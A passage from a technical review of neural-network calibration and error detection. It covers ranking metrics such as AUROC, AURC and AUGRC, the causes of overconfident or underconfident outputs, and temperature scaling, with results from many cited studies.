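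*Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2021) derives a linear law under which a higher AUROC implies a lower ECE. The law assumes a single bin, which reduces ECE to the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. It can't hold in general, because the swap leaves that difference at zero for B but lowers AUROC from 0.77 to 0.23. The paper's experiments are more informative. On CIFAR-100, a training loss designed to improve the ranking raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.881 and cut ECE from 19.1% to 12.5%. Label smoothing cut ECE much further but made the ranking worse.

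AUROC doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a change that makes a classifier less accurate can raise its AUROC if the extra mistakes are easy to spot. The safest comparisons are between different confidence scores for the same set of predictions.

### Risk and coverage

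Suppose a user acts only on predictions above some confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions that pass, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve.

B's 500 most confident predictions have a risk of 5%, and all 1,000 have a risk of 25%. With ties broken at random, the risk is 0.05 up to a coverage of one half and 0.45 − 0.2/c at any higher coverage c. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 0.111 for B and C, and 0.25 for A, whose curve is flat. A perfect ranking of the same predictions, with all 750 correct ones first, would have an AURC of 0.034.

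The table adds what happens above a threshold of 0.85:

| Model | AUROC | AURC | Predictions above 0.85 | Share of the model's errors above 0.85 | Error rate above 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0% | – |
| B | 0.77 | 0.111 | 500 | 10% | 5% |
| C | 0.77 | 0.111 | 1,000 | 100% | 25% |
| B, values swapped | 0.23 | 0.389 | 500 | 90% | 45% |

The last three columns depend on the confidence values as well as their order, so they distinguish B from C. A user of C could get B's result by raising the threshold to 0.95, but would need labelled examples to find that value. A has no confident errors only because it makes no confident predictions, so the share of errors above a threshold means little without the number of predictions above it.

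Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both accuracy and ranking. Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, found in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking raises the risk at every coverage, and raises it most at the smallest coverages, which include only a few predictions. In a test set of 10,000, it adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got a better AURC because of a few such errors.

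Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of the accepted ones. It then depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

This gives 0.125 for A and 0.075 for B and C, and an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. AUGRC is the better summary for comparing methods. But someone who plans to act only on the most confident 10% of predictions would do best to use the risk at 10% coverage, which is the error rate among those predictions.

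A perfect ranking may also be impossible, so an AUROC well below 1 does not always mean a poor confidence score. If B's hard inputs are so ambiguous that anyone would get 45% of them wrong, no confidence score can pick out those errors in advance. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between a real curve and the perfect one to ambiguous or noisy labels, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, limited data, and practical problems such as incomplete training or changed inputs. In their experiments on CIFAR images that several people had labelled, the curves were worst for the images on which the labellers disagreed most.

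### The maximum-probability baseline

Confidence, which researchers on error detection often call maximum softmax probability, became the standard score for spotting errors through Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers for images and text, divided the test predictions into correct and wrong ones, and measured how well confidence separated the two groups. These are six of their nine tasks:

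| Task | Test error | AUROC | Mean confidence on errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The other three tasks gave AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. So more peaked outputs were more often right on every task, even though the networks were small and simple by today's standards.

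Model A is perfectly calibrated, yet its mean confidence on its errors is 0.75. The last column therefore doesn't establish that softmax probabilities are misleading when read directly. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the column as evidence for that conclusion, which may still be correct.

If errors are rare, flagging low-confidence predictions can produce many false alarms even when AUROC is high. On MNIST, about 48% of the least confident predictions were errors, averaged over thresholds, compared with 1.7% of predictions chosen at random, so roughly half of the flags were false alarms.

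### Attempts to beat it

Researchers have since proposed dozens of other scores, some of which require extra training or use information from inside the network. Jaeger and colleagues compared many of them on six image datasets, using ordinary test images and several kinds of altered ones, and none beat maximum probability across the full range of tests. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found the same for medical images, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset.

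The maximum-probability baseline has held up well since then. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared it with 18 other published scores on distorted and unusual versions of ImageNet photographs. On two of the three networks they report in most detail, none of the 18 had a higher average AUROC than the baseline. On the third, one score beat it by 0.0002. Their own method, which adds a second signal to maximum probability, raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where the baseline was weakest, but only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 where it was strongest.

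The choice of network can matter more than the choice of confidence score. Galil and colleagues used maximum probability as the score for 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate at 47% coverage, meaning on the 47% of photographs where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, but it had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than a second, smaller transformer that exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

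Calibration was a poor guide to the ranking in this collection. Models with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, but the rank correlation was only −0.44. Among 28 models from the XCiT family, it was +0.76, so the models with better ranking were usually worse calibrated.

Rounding can erase the ranking of extremely peaked outputs. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, so any value within about 0.00000003 of 1 is rounded to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of a vision transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10, leaving them tied. For the same network and the same predictions, AUROC was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or a higher temperature before the softmax.

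### Maximum probability, entropy and the top-two margin

Two other simple scores use the same softmax output. One is entropy, and the other is the margin between the two largest probabilities. With two classes, all three scores put the inputs in the same order. With four classes they can each prefer a different output (zeros are rounded):

| Output | Maximum probability | Entropy | Top-two margin |
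| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Y: 0.52, 0.48, 0, 0 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Z: 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 0.40 |

X has the highest maximum probability, Y the lowest entropy and Z the widest margin. If the network is fully calibrated, X is the most likely to be right, because the maximum probability then equals the chance of being right, and no other score computed from the output can rank the predictions better. A doctor choosing the next test may find it useful that Y nearly rules out two classes, but Y's prediction has only about a 50% chance of being right.

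If the network is miscalibrated, another score, such as the margin, can do better than the maximum probability. Suppose the network is underconfident and its logits should be twice as large. Doubling them gives maximum probabilities of 0.78 for X, 0.54 for Y and 0.82 for Z, so Z, which has the largest margin, is now the most likely to be right. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can therefore change which inputs the network is most confident about.

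This helps explain why studies disagree about temperature scaling. Galil and colleagues found that it improved AUROC for most of their models, mainly those that needed a temperature below 1. Models that needed a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that it barely changed the ranking in three CIFAR-100 networks. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), which tuned more than 20 scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, also links the potential for improvement to underconfidence. After tuning, classifiers of similar accuracy ranked their errors about equally well.

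Without such tuning, entropy and maximum probability usually perform about equally well. Jaeger and colleagues measured an AURC of 0.0056 for both with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, maximum probability was somewhat better, with an AURC of 0.070 compared with 0.077 for entropy.

### Examining confident errors

Sorting a model's wrong predictions on held-out data from highest to lowest confidence puts its confident errors at the top. Even a good model will usually have some. If the model is calibrated, the expected number of errors above a confidence threshold is the sum of 1 − confidence over all predictions above that threshold. Above 0.85, B should make 25 errors and makes 25. If a model makes many more errors than expected, as C does, it is overconfident in that range.

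Some of a model's most confident errors will actually be mistakes in the labels. Traub and colleagues studied a method that made 446 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only about four of those errors were among the most confident 27% of its predictions, and the images it got wrong most confidently were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Even when few labels are wrong, they can outnumber the real errors of a confident model. If a model is right 99.9% of the time but 1% of the labels are wrong, it will appear to make about 110 errors in 10,000 predictions instead of 10.

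When a confident prediction disagrees with the dataset's label, several people can relabel the image without seeing either one. If they agree with the model, the label was wrong, and if they agree with the original label, the model was wrong. If they disagree among themselves, the image is ambiguous, and a confidence of 0.99 was unjustified whichever class the dataset lists as true. The sample should also include confident predictions that counted as correct, because some of those labels will be wrong too, and fixing only the labels that count against the model would make it look better than it is.

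Shin and Kim offer an explanation for why softmax scores can miss real failures. One of their networks represents each photograph as 768 numbers before computing the logits. From any given point, small changes in only one of 768 independent directions affect the confidence, to a first approximation. Two photographs can therefore get the same confidence even if only one looks typical of the predicted class. Their method measures how far a photograph lies from training examples of the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation, and combines this distance with the maximum probability. It can't detect an error when the photograph looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

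### Good averages and bad subgroups

An AUROC for a whole test set can be high only because some groups of inputs are easier than others. Model B, for example, has an AUROC of 0.77 overall but 0.50 within both the easy and the hard group, because every input in a group gets the same confidence. Someone who used B only on hard inputs could not use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

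Within a subgroup, a model can even tend to be more confident in its wrong decisions than in its right ones. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model that detects misbehaviour by AI systems. Over 9,979 items, the model's confidence separated right from wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.745. The AUROC was 0.878 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way a system is scored) but 0.355 for social bias, where the most confident tenth of its decisions were all wrong. This is probably because the general question put to the model did not describe what the social-bias labels meant. Evaluators should compute AUROC and list confident errors separately for each group that matters. They should also report the number of errors in each group, because an AUROC based on few errors is mostly noise.

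In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) tested two networks that outline brain tumours, SegResNet and UNet-Res, on scans of 126 patients. They ran each network 20 times per patient with random parts switched off, averaged the probabilities for each voxel (a small cube of the scan), and used the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. Entropy separated wrong voxels from right ones almost equally well in both networks, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.975. But nearly all of a scan is easy background, so an AUROC can be this high simply because entropy is greater near the tumour than far from it.

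On the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast dye and that doctors use to judge whether treatment is working, SegResNet was more accurate than UNet-Res but had higher entropy. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert outline and is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.918, against 0.714 for UNet-Res. Its entropy was 0.336, against 0.054 for UNet-Res. Low entropy alone proves little, because UNet-Res also had low entropy on the whole tumour, where its outlines were slightly better than SegResNet's. But on the enhancing tumour, UNet-Res's entropy stayed near zero however bad the outline was, so it could not be used to separate patients with a Dice error above 40% from patients with good outlines. SegResNet's entropy rose with the error.

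Wong and colleagues describe this mainly as a calibration failure and report an ECE of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, but that number is incompatible with their other results. They also report that about 40% of voxels were enhancing tumour whatever the predicted probability, so the gap in any bin could be at most 0.60. The ECE is also too high for the Dice score of 0.714, which means that of all the voxels marked by the network or the experts, about 56% were marked by both. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the predicted probability is off by at most 0.5 on those voxels and by at most 1 on the rest, so ECE could not be much above 0.72. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore the flat entropy, which comes from one network on one dataset. The flat entropy is also a failure of ranking within the region, which a separate AUROC for the enhancing tumour would have tested directly.

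## Why networks come out too peaked or too flat

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which is strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the trained model would be calibrated. A real network trains on a limited set of examples, often hundreds of times each, and it can classify all of them correctly while still making mistakes on new ones. Much of the overconfidence reported in the literature comes from this difference between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. Underconfidence usually comes from training methods that discourage peaked outputs.

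### Log loss after the last training error

A network classifies a training example correctly once the true class has the largest logit, but the log loss, −log p, reaches zero only when p is 1, which no finite logits can produce. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and fox were 2, 1 and 0. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.41 with these logits, 0.14 when they are doubled and 0.02 when they are quadrupled. If it shows a dog, the loss rises from 1.41 to 2.14 to 4.02.

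More generally, if c multiplies all the logits z, the loss on one example changes with c at the rate

Σ p_k z_k − z_true

which is the average logit, weighted by the network's own probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. When the true class has the largest logit, this is negative for every c. On a training set without errors, larger logits therefore always mean a lower loss, and no finite scale is best. On data with errors there is a best scale, because the loss on a wrong prediction can grow without limit while the loss on a right one can only fall to zero.

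Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right and 90% of new examples right, with the same confidence everywhere:

| Confidence | Log loss, training data | Log loss, new data | ECE, new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 0.099 |

Training moves the network down the table, because only the first loss column affects the weights.

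Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues followed this process in a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They trained it for 350 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150. From then on, log loss and ECE on the test images rose. The rise in log loss came entirely from wrong predictions, since the loss on correct ones kept falling. Entropy fell for both, so the network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

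A network can enlarge its logits by enlarging the weights of its last layer. Mukhoti and colleagues compared these weights in an ordinary network and in networks trained on focal loss, which puts less emphasis on examples the network already fits well. The focal-loss networks had larger weights at first, but the ordinary network's weights became larger between epochs 150 and 250, as it became miscalibrated. This timing is consistent with larger weights causing the miscalibration, although focal loss changes more than the size of the weights.

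*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) measured ECE on both training and test data. One experiment trained a small vision transformer for 100 epochs on 10,000 synthetic images to tell cars from trucks. Early on, ECE was below 0.05 on both sets even though the test error was above 20%. Later, the training error and training ECE approached zero, while test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. This is the expected end point, because ECE equals the error rate when every confidence is 1. Another network was trained on fresh images in every epoch, so it could not memorise them. Its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

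Across several architectures, the difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. If that holds, a network with 99% training accuracy and 97% test accuracy should have a test ECE at most 0.02 above its training ECE. With accuracies of 100% and 75%, the difference could be as large as 0.25. Carrell and colleagues present this as a regularity, with exceptions, in networks trained with log loss.

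Stopping training earlier can improve calibration, but it lowers accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point by ECE on validation data, the ordinary network's test ECE improved, but its test error became significantly higher. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. The two reach their lowest values at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. The paper recommends training until refinement error is lowest and correcting the confidence afterwards.

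### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

The overconfident 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues came as a surprise in 2017, because a well-known study from 2005 had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. To find out what had changed, they varied several features of the networks:

- In ResNets on CIFAR-100 with 64 filters per layer, ECE grew substantially as they added layers. In 14-layer ResNets it grew as they added filters. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
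- Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training, made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated, at high and low learning rates alike.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration went on improving well past the amount of decay that gave the best accuracy.

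The effects of network size and weight decay fit this mechanism well. A larger network can fit all its training examples and then push the loss closer to zero, while weight decay penalises the large weights that produce large logits. Batch normalisation is harder to explain this way, and Guo and colleagues did not claim to know how it acts. They wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these findings.

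They also recorded a phase late in training when accuracy improved while log loss got worse. The network was a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, trained with a method that skips layers at random. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 250, test error and test log loss both fell immediately. For the rest of training, test error improved from 29% to 27%, but log loss rose as the network's probabilities got worse. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have meant two more errors per hundred predictions.

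### Differences between model families

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ImageNet, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. BiT, a family of large pre-trained ResNets, was too. Within most families, the bigger networks still had slightly higher ECE. For example, the bigger of two vision transformers misclassified 11.8% of images and had an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller misclassified 19.4% and had an ECE of 0.010.

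The amount of pre-training data made no consistent difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After a temperature correction, the smaller network had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and the larger one had ECEs of 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Longer pre-training slightly raised the larger network's ECE, from 0.019 to 0.028, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, while cutting its classification error from 23.2% to 17.6%. Since neither size nor pre-training fully explained the differences between families, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major cause.

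Later results make that conclusion less secure. When Tan and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet from scratch, their vision transformers were much worse calibrated than their ResNet. The 50-layer ResNet had an ECE of 3.4% at 77.0% accuracy, while a small transformer, ViT-S/16, had 9.7% at 71.4%. They suggest that the earlier transformers were well calibrated because of pre-training. Minderer and colleagues had varied pre-training only for BiT, a convolutional family, so their experiments can't rule this out. But the newer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because the transformers trained for 300 epochs and the ResNet for 100, with different optimisers.

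### How outputs become too flat

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reports that many recent image models, including variants of the vision transformer, are underconfident. It adds that many calibration methods assume overconfidence and make such models worse.

Soft targets are the best understood cause. With an ordinary target, 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss on a correctly classified example. Label smoothing changes this by spreading a small share of the target evenly over all classes. If the share is 0.1 and there are 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the output equals the target, which happens when the labelled class's logit is ln 9001 ≈ 9.1 above each of the others. Widening this gap further raises the loss.

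A network that fits these targets perfectly has a confidence of 0.90 on the training images and classifies them all correctly. If its confidence is also 0.90 on new images, it is underconfident by 0.05 when it gets 95% of them right and overconfident by 0.10 when it gets 80% right. The same amount of smoothing can be too much for one task and too little for another. Minderer and colleagues found only one strongly underconfident family of networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was also the only one trained with label smoothing. When they trained a similar network with different amounts of smoothing, more smoothing lowered its confidence, as expected.

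Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image, can have a similar effect. One form, mixup, blends two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Cropping or distorting images can also make a network's outputs too flat, even though the labels don't change. For example, a network might get 80% of its heavily distorted training images right and be calibrated on them. Clean test images are easier, so it might get 88% of those right. If its mean confidence rises only to 84%, it is underconfident on the test images.

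Large-scale pre-training probably contributes less directly. A network that sees many millions of images only a few times each can't memorise them, much like the network that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh images, so it lacks the main thing that raises confidence. This alone should bring confidence close to accuracy, but if the training also includes soft targets or heavy augmentation, which lower confidence, little remains to offset them.

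*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) covers three newer image models with extensive pre-training and strong regularisation: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. All three were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, whereas an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. A single fitted temperature reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so most of its calibration error came from outputs that were too flat overall.

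ConvNeXt is convolutional, and BEiT and EVA are transformers, so their underconfidence can't come from either design alone. The size of the pre-training dataset doesn't fully explain it either, since the better-calibrated vision transformer was trained on a dataset of about the same size. The remaining candidates are the pre-training method, augmentation and regularisation. Hekler and colleagues did not test these separately, which would have required retraining large networks many times, and they examined only one version of each model.

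They did find that the pattern depends on the task. They fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and a vision transformer on breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. On all four types of image, the two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers. A model's underconfidence on ImageNet is therefore a poor predictor of its calibration after fine-tuning. Pre-training doesn't always make a model underconfident, either. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five foundation models for time series and found them neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident.

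Flat outputs can also come from a mismatch between the training loss and the softmax. Some engineers train the raw logits with squared error, using targets of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, a perfect fit gives a softmax confidence of only e / (e + 9) = 0.23, even though every prediction is right. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports this severe underconfidence on CIFAR-10. It happens because the logits are fitted to 0 and 1 before the softmax is applied. The paper attributes it to squared error not being a proper scoring rule, but squared error on probabilities is the Brier score, which is proper.

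### Curvature and confidence

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* is mainly about a different possible cause, the curvature of the training loss. Morosini and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using five optimisers (rules for updating the weights) at four learning rates each. Throughout training they recorded ECE and the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian. On the training data, both quantities rose early, peaked at about the same time and then fell. These are the correlations between them over the course of training:

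| Optimiser | Training data | Test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The link almost disappears on test data for AdamW and Muon. Morosini and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin m, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. With K classes, the probability that the network fails to give to the true class satisfies

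1 − p ≤ (K − 1) e^(−m)

Once the network gets every training example right, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so any calibration error on the training data is underconfidence. Training ECE is then the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted class, and it approaches zero as the margins grow. Curvature also falls, provided there is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the logits, because the second derivative of log loss with respect to the logits shrinks as the outputs become more peaked. With two classes, this derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Late in training, low curvature therefore accompanies more peaked outputs on the training data.

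The theory is much less informative about new data. Every wrong prediction has a margin of zero or less, so its term in the average that sets the upper limit on ECE is at least 1. With ten classes and 20% errors, that limit is at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is uninformative because ECE can never exceed 1. The theorem doesn't explain the high test correlations observed for three optimisers. Two quantities that both change during training can also correlate strongly without one causing the other.

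To look for a cause, Morosini and colleagues compared optimisers that affect curvature differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its training ECE peaked about as high. Muon, which evens out the size of updates in different directions, had a much lower peak without reaching a flatter minimum, so low curvature did not explain its lower training ECE. Muon's advantage did not carry over to test data, where its ECE stayed high.

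They then designed a training loss to preserve margins under small changes to the image. With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it reduced test ECE under all four optimisers they tried, from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon but only from 0.020 to 0.017 with sharpness-aware minimisation. Accuracy also rose by 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points, so some of the drop in ECE may come from less overfitting in general. With SGD and AdamW, focal loss gave a lower ECE than the new loss. All these experiments used small images and networks.

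Tan and colleagues offer a more direct connection between curvature and peakedness. Each step of sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. Under an assumption about the curvature along the way, Tan and colleagues prove that the move lowers the true class's probability from p to some smaller value q, and that

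loss after the move ≥ loss before − λ H(p) + H(q), where λ = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

H is the entropy of a two-way split, such as p and 1 − p. Because λ is greater than 1, they read the inequality as an implicit reward for higher entropy at the original weights. The reward grows as p approaches 1, so it acts mostly late in training, when overconfidence develops.

The inequality supports that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because it gives only a lower limit on the loss. For example, if p is 0.99 and q is 0.95, then λ is 5 and the right-hand side is −0.07. Log loss is never negative, so the inequality adds no constraint in this case. For batches of several examples, the result also applies only to the geometric mean of their probabilities.

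The experimental results are stronger. On ImageNet, with accuracy and ECE in percent:

| Network | Accuracy, usual optimiser | ECE, usual optimiser | Accuracy, sharpness-aware | ECE, sharpness-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 3.4 | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| ViT-S/32 | 65.0 | 9.1 | 69.2 | 3.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 71.4 | 9.7 | 75.4 | 1.8 |

The transformers also became about four points more accurate, so their lower ECE may partly reflect better generalisation. ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE fell by more than half. Fitting a temperature removes most of the difference in ECE for ResNet-50 (1.8 against 1.5), but a clear difference remains for ViT-S/16 (3.7 against 1.7).

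These results are compatible with the finding that sharpness-aware minimisation did little for training ECE, because the two studies measured different things. In the 20-layer ResNets of Morosini and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation gave a training ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.000 for SGD, and a test ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.081. Slightly flatter outputs raise ECE on training data that the network always gets right, but lower it on new data where the network makes mistakes.

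### Diagnosing a mismatch

The same gap between confidence and accuracy can have several causes, and measurements on training data help tell them apart. Each check below needs labelled examples that the network did not train on.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss on new data rises while the error rate holds steady or falls | Log loss overfitting | Plot log loss separately for right and wrong predictions over training. Only the wrong ones should get worse. |
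| Confidence is above accuracy on new data, and training accuracy is near 100% | Too many passes over too little data, or too little weight decay | Compare accuracy and ECE on training and new data, then retrain with more data or more weight decay. |
| Confidence is below accuracy on both training and new data | Soft targets, or squared error on raw logits | Compare mean training confidence with the largest target value, such as 0.90. |
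| Confidence is below accuracy on clean new images only | Heavy augmentation | Apply the training distortions to held-out images and see whether the gap closes. |
| A pre-trained model becomes overconfident after fine-tuning | Memorisation of a small fine-tuning set | Measure confidence and accuracy on new data at several points during fine-tuning. |
| Mean confidence matches accuracy, but ECE is high | Overconfidence in some ranges or classes and underconfidence in others | Draw a reliability diagram for all predictions and one for each large class. |

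## Correcting confidence after training with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Fitting T takes a fraction of a second and can remove much of the error in a large network's confidence, so retraining, which takes a lot of compute, is often unnecessary. The method works best when the outputs are too peaked, or too flat, to a similar degree on every input.

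### Fitting the temperature

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Run the trained network on them and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss on these examples, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. From then on, divide the logits of every input by this T.
5. Measure accuracy, confidence, entropy, log loss and ECE again on a third set of examples.

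Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images to fit the temperature. The held-out examples should resemble the inputs that the network will receive in use. If only a model's probabilities are available, their logarithms can replace the logits. For any one input, the two differ by the same constant for every class, which doesn't change the softmax output.

To find the best T, write β for 1/T. The log loss on one example is

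log Σ e^(βz_k) − βz_true

Like the multiplier c in the previous section, β changes this loss at the rate Σ p_k z_k − z_true. At the lowest average loss, these rates average to zero over the held-out examples, so

mean of z_true = mean of Σ p_k z_k

The left side is the mean logit of the true class. The right side is what that mean would be if the model's probabilities were correct. Raising T moves probability towards smaller logits, which lowers the right side and leaves the left side unchanged. If the right side exceeds the left side at T = 1, the best T is above 1.

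The rate at which the loss changes with β increases with β, because its derivative is the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. The loss is therefore a convex function of β, and a computer can find its minimum by repeatedly halving an interval. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is only one minimum if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so minimizing it would make the network completely certain of its predictions. A perfect score usually means that the held-out set is too small. One remedy is to forbid values of T below 1. Another, used in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, is to mix the uniform distribution into the corrected output with weight 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of held-out examples.

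The condition also means that, at the best T, the mean entropy on the held-out examples equals the log loss. The entropy of an output is log Σ e^(βz_k) − β Σ p_k z_k, which differs from the log loss only in its last term, and the condition makes the last terms equal on average. Guo and colleagues fitted a temperature throughout the training of a CIFAR-100 network, and the corrected entropy and log loss coincided. The fitted T rose as training went on and the network's uncorrected entropy fell. Because the correction makes mean entropy and log loss match, comparing them cannot detect any miscalibration that remains.

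Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so it cannot change accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction has this property. If a correction multiplies the logits by a matrix, adds a constant to each, and never changes the predicted class for any logits, it gives the same output as some temperature. More flexible corrections must either be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions.

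### Results from 2017 and 2026

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same β to two-class forecasts as a test of their calibration. The 2017 results made it popular for neural networks. These are the figures for the overconfident 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Correction | ECE | Test error | Log loss |
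| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class. Both include temperature scaling as a special case, so they can fit the held-out data at least as well. With 100 classes, however, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit to 5,000 images, and it did much worse on new images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

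Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. In 20 image experiments with up to 200 classes, temperature scaling reduced ECE by an average of 8.6 percentage points and log loss by 0.54. For eight ImageNet networks, the reductions were 3.2 points and 0.04. Models for tables of mixed data, such as ages and prices, often needed little correction. In 84 experiments that used recent models of this kind to predict more than two classes, even the best method barely improved the Brier score, and temperature scaling made it very slightly worse.

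### Temperatures below 1

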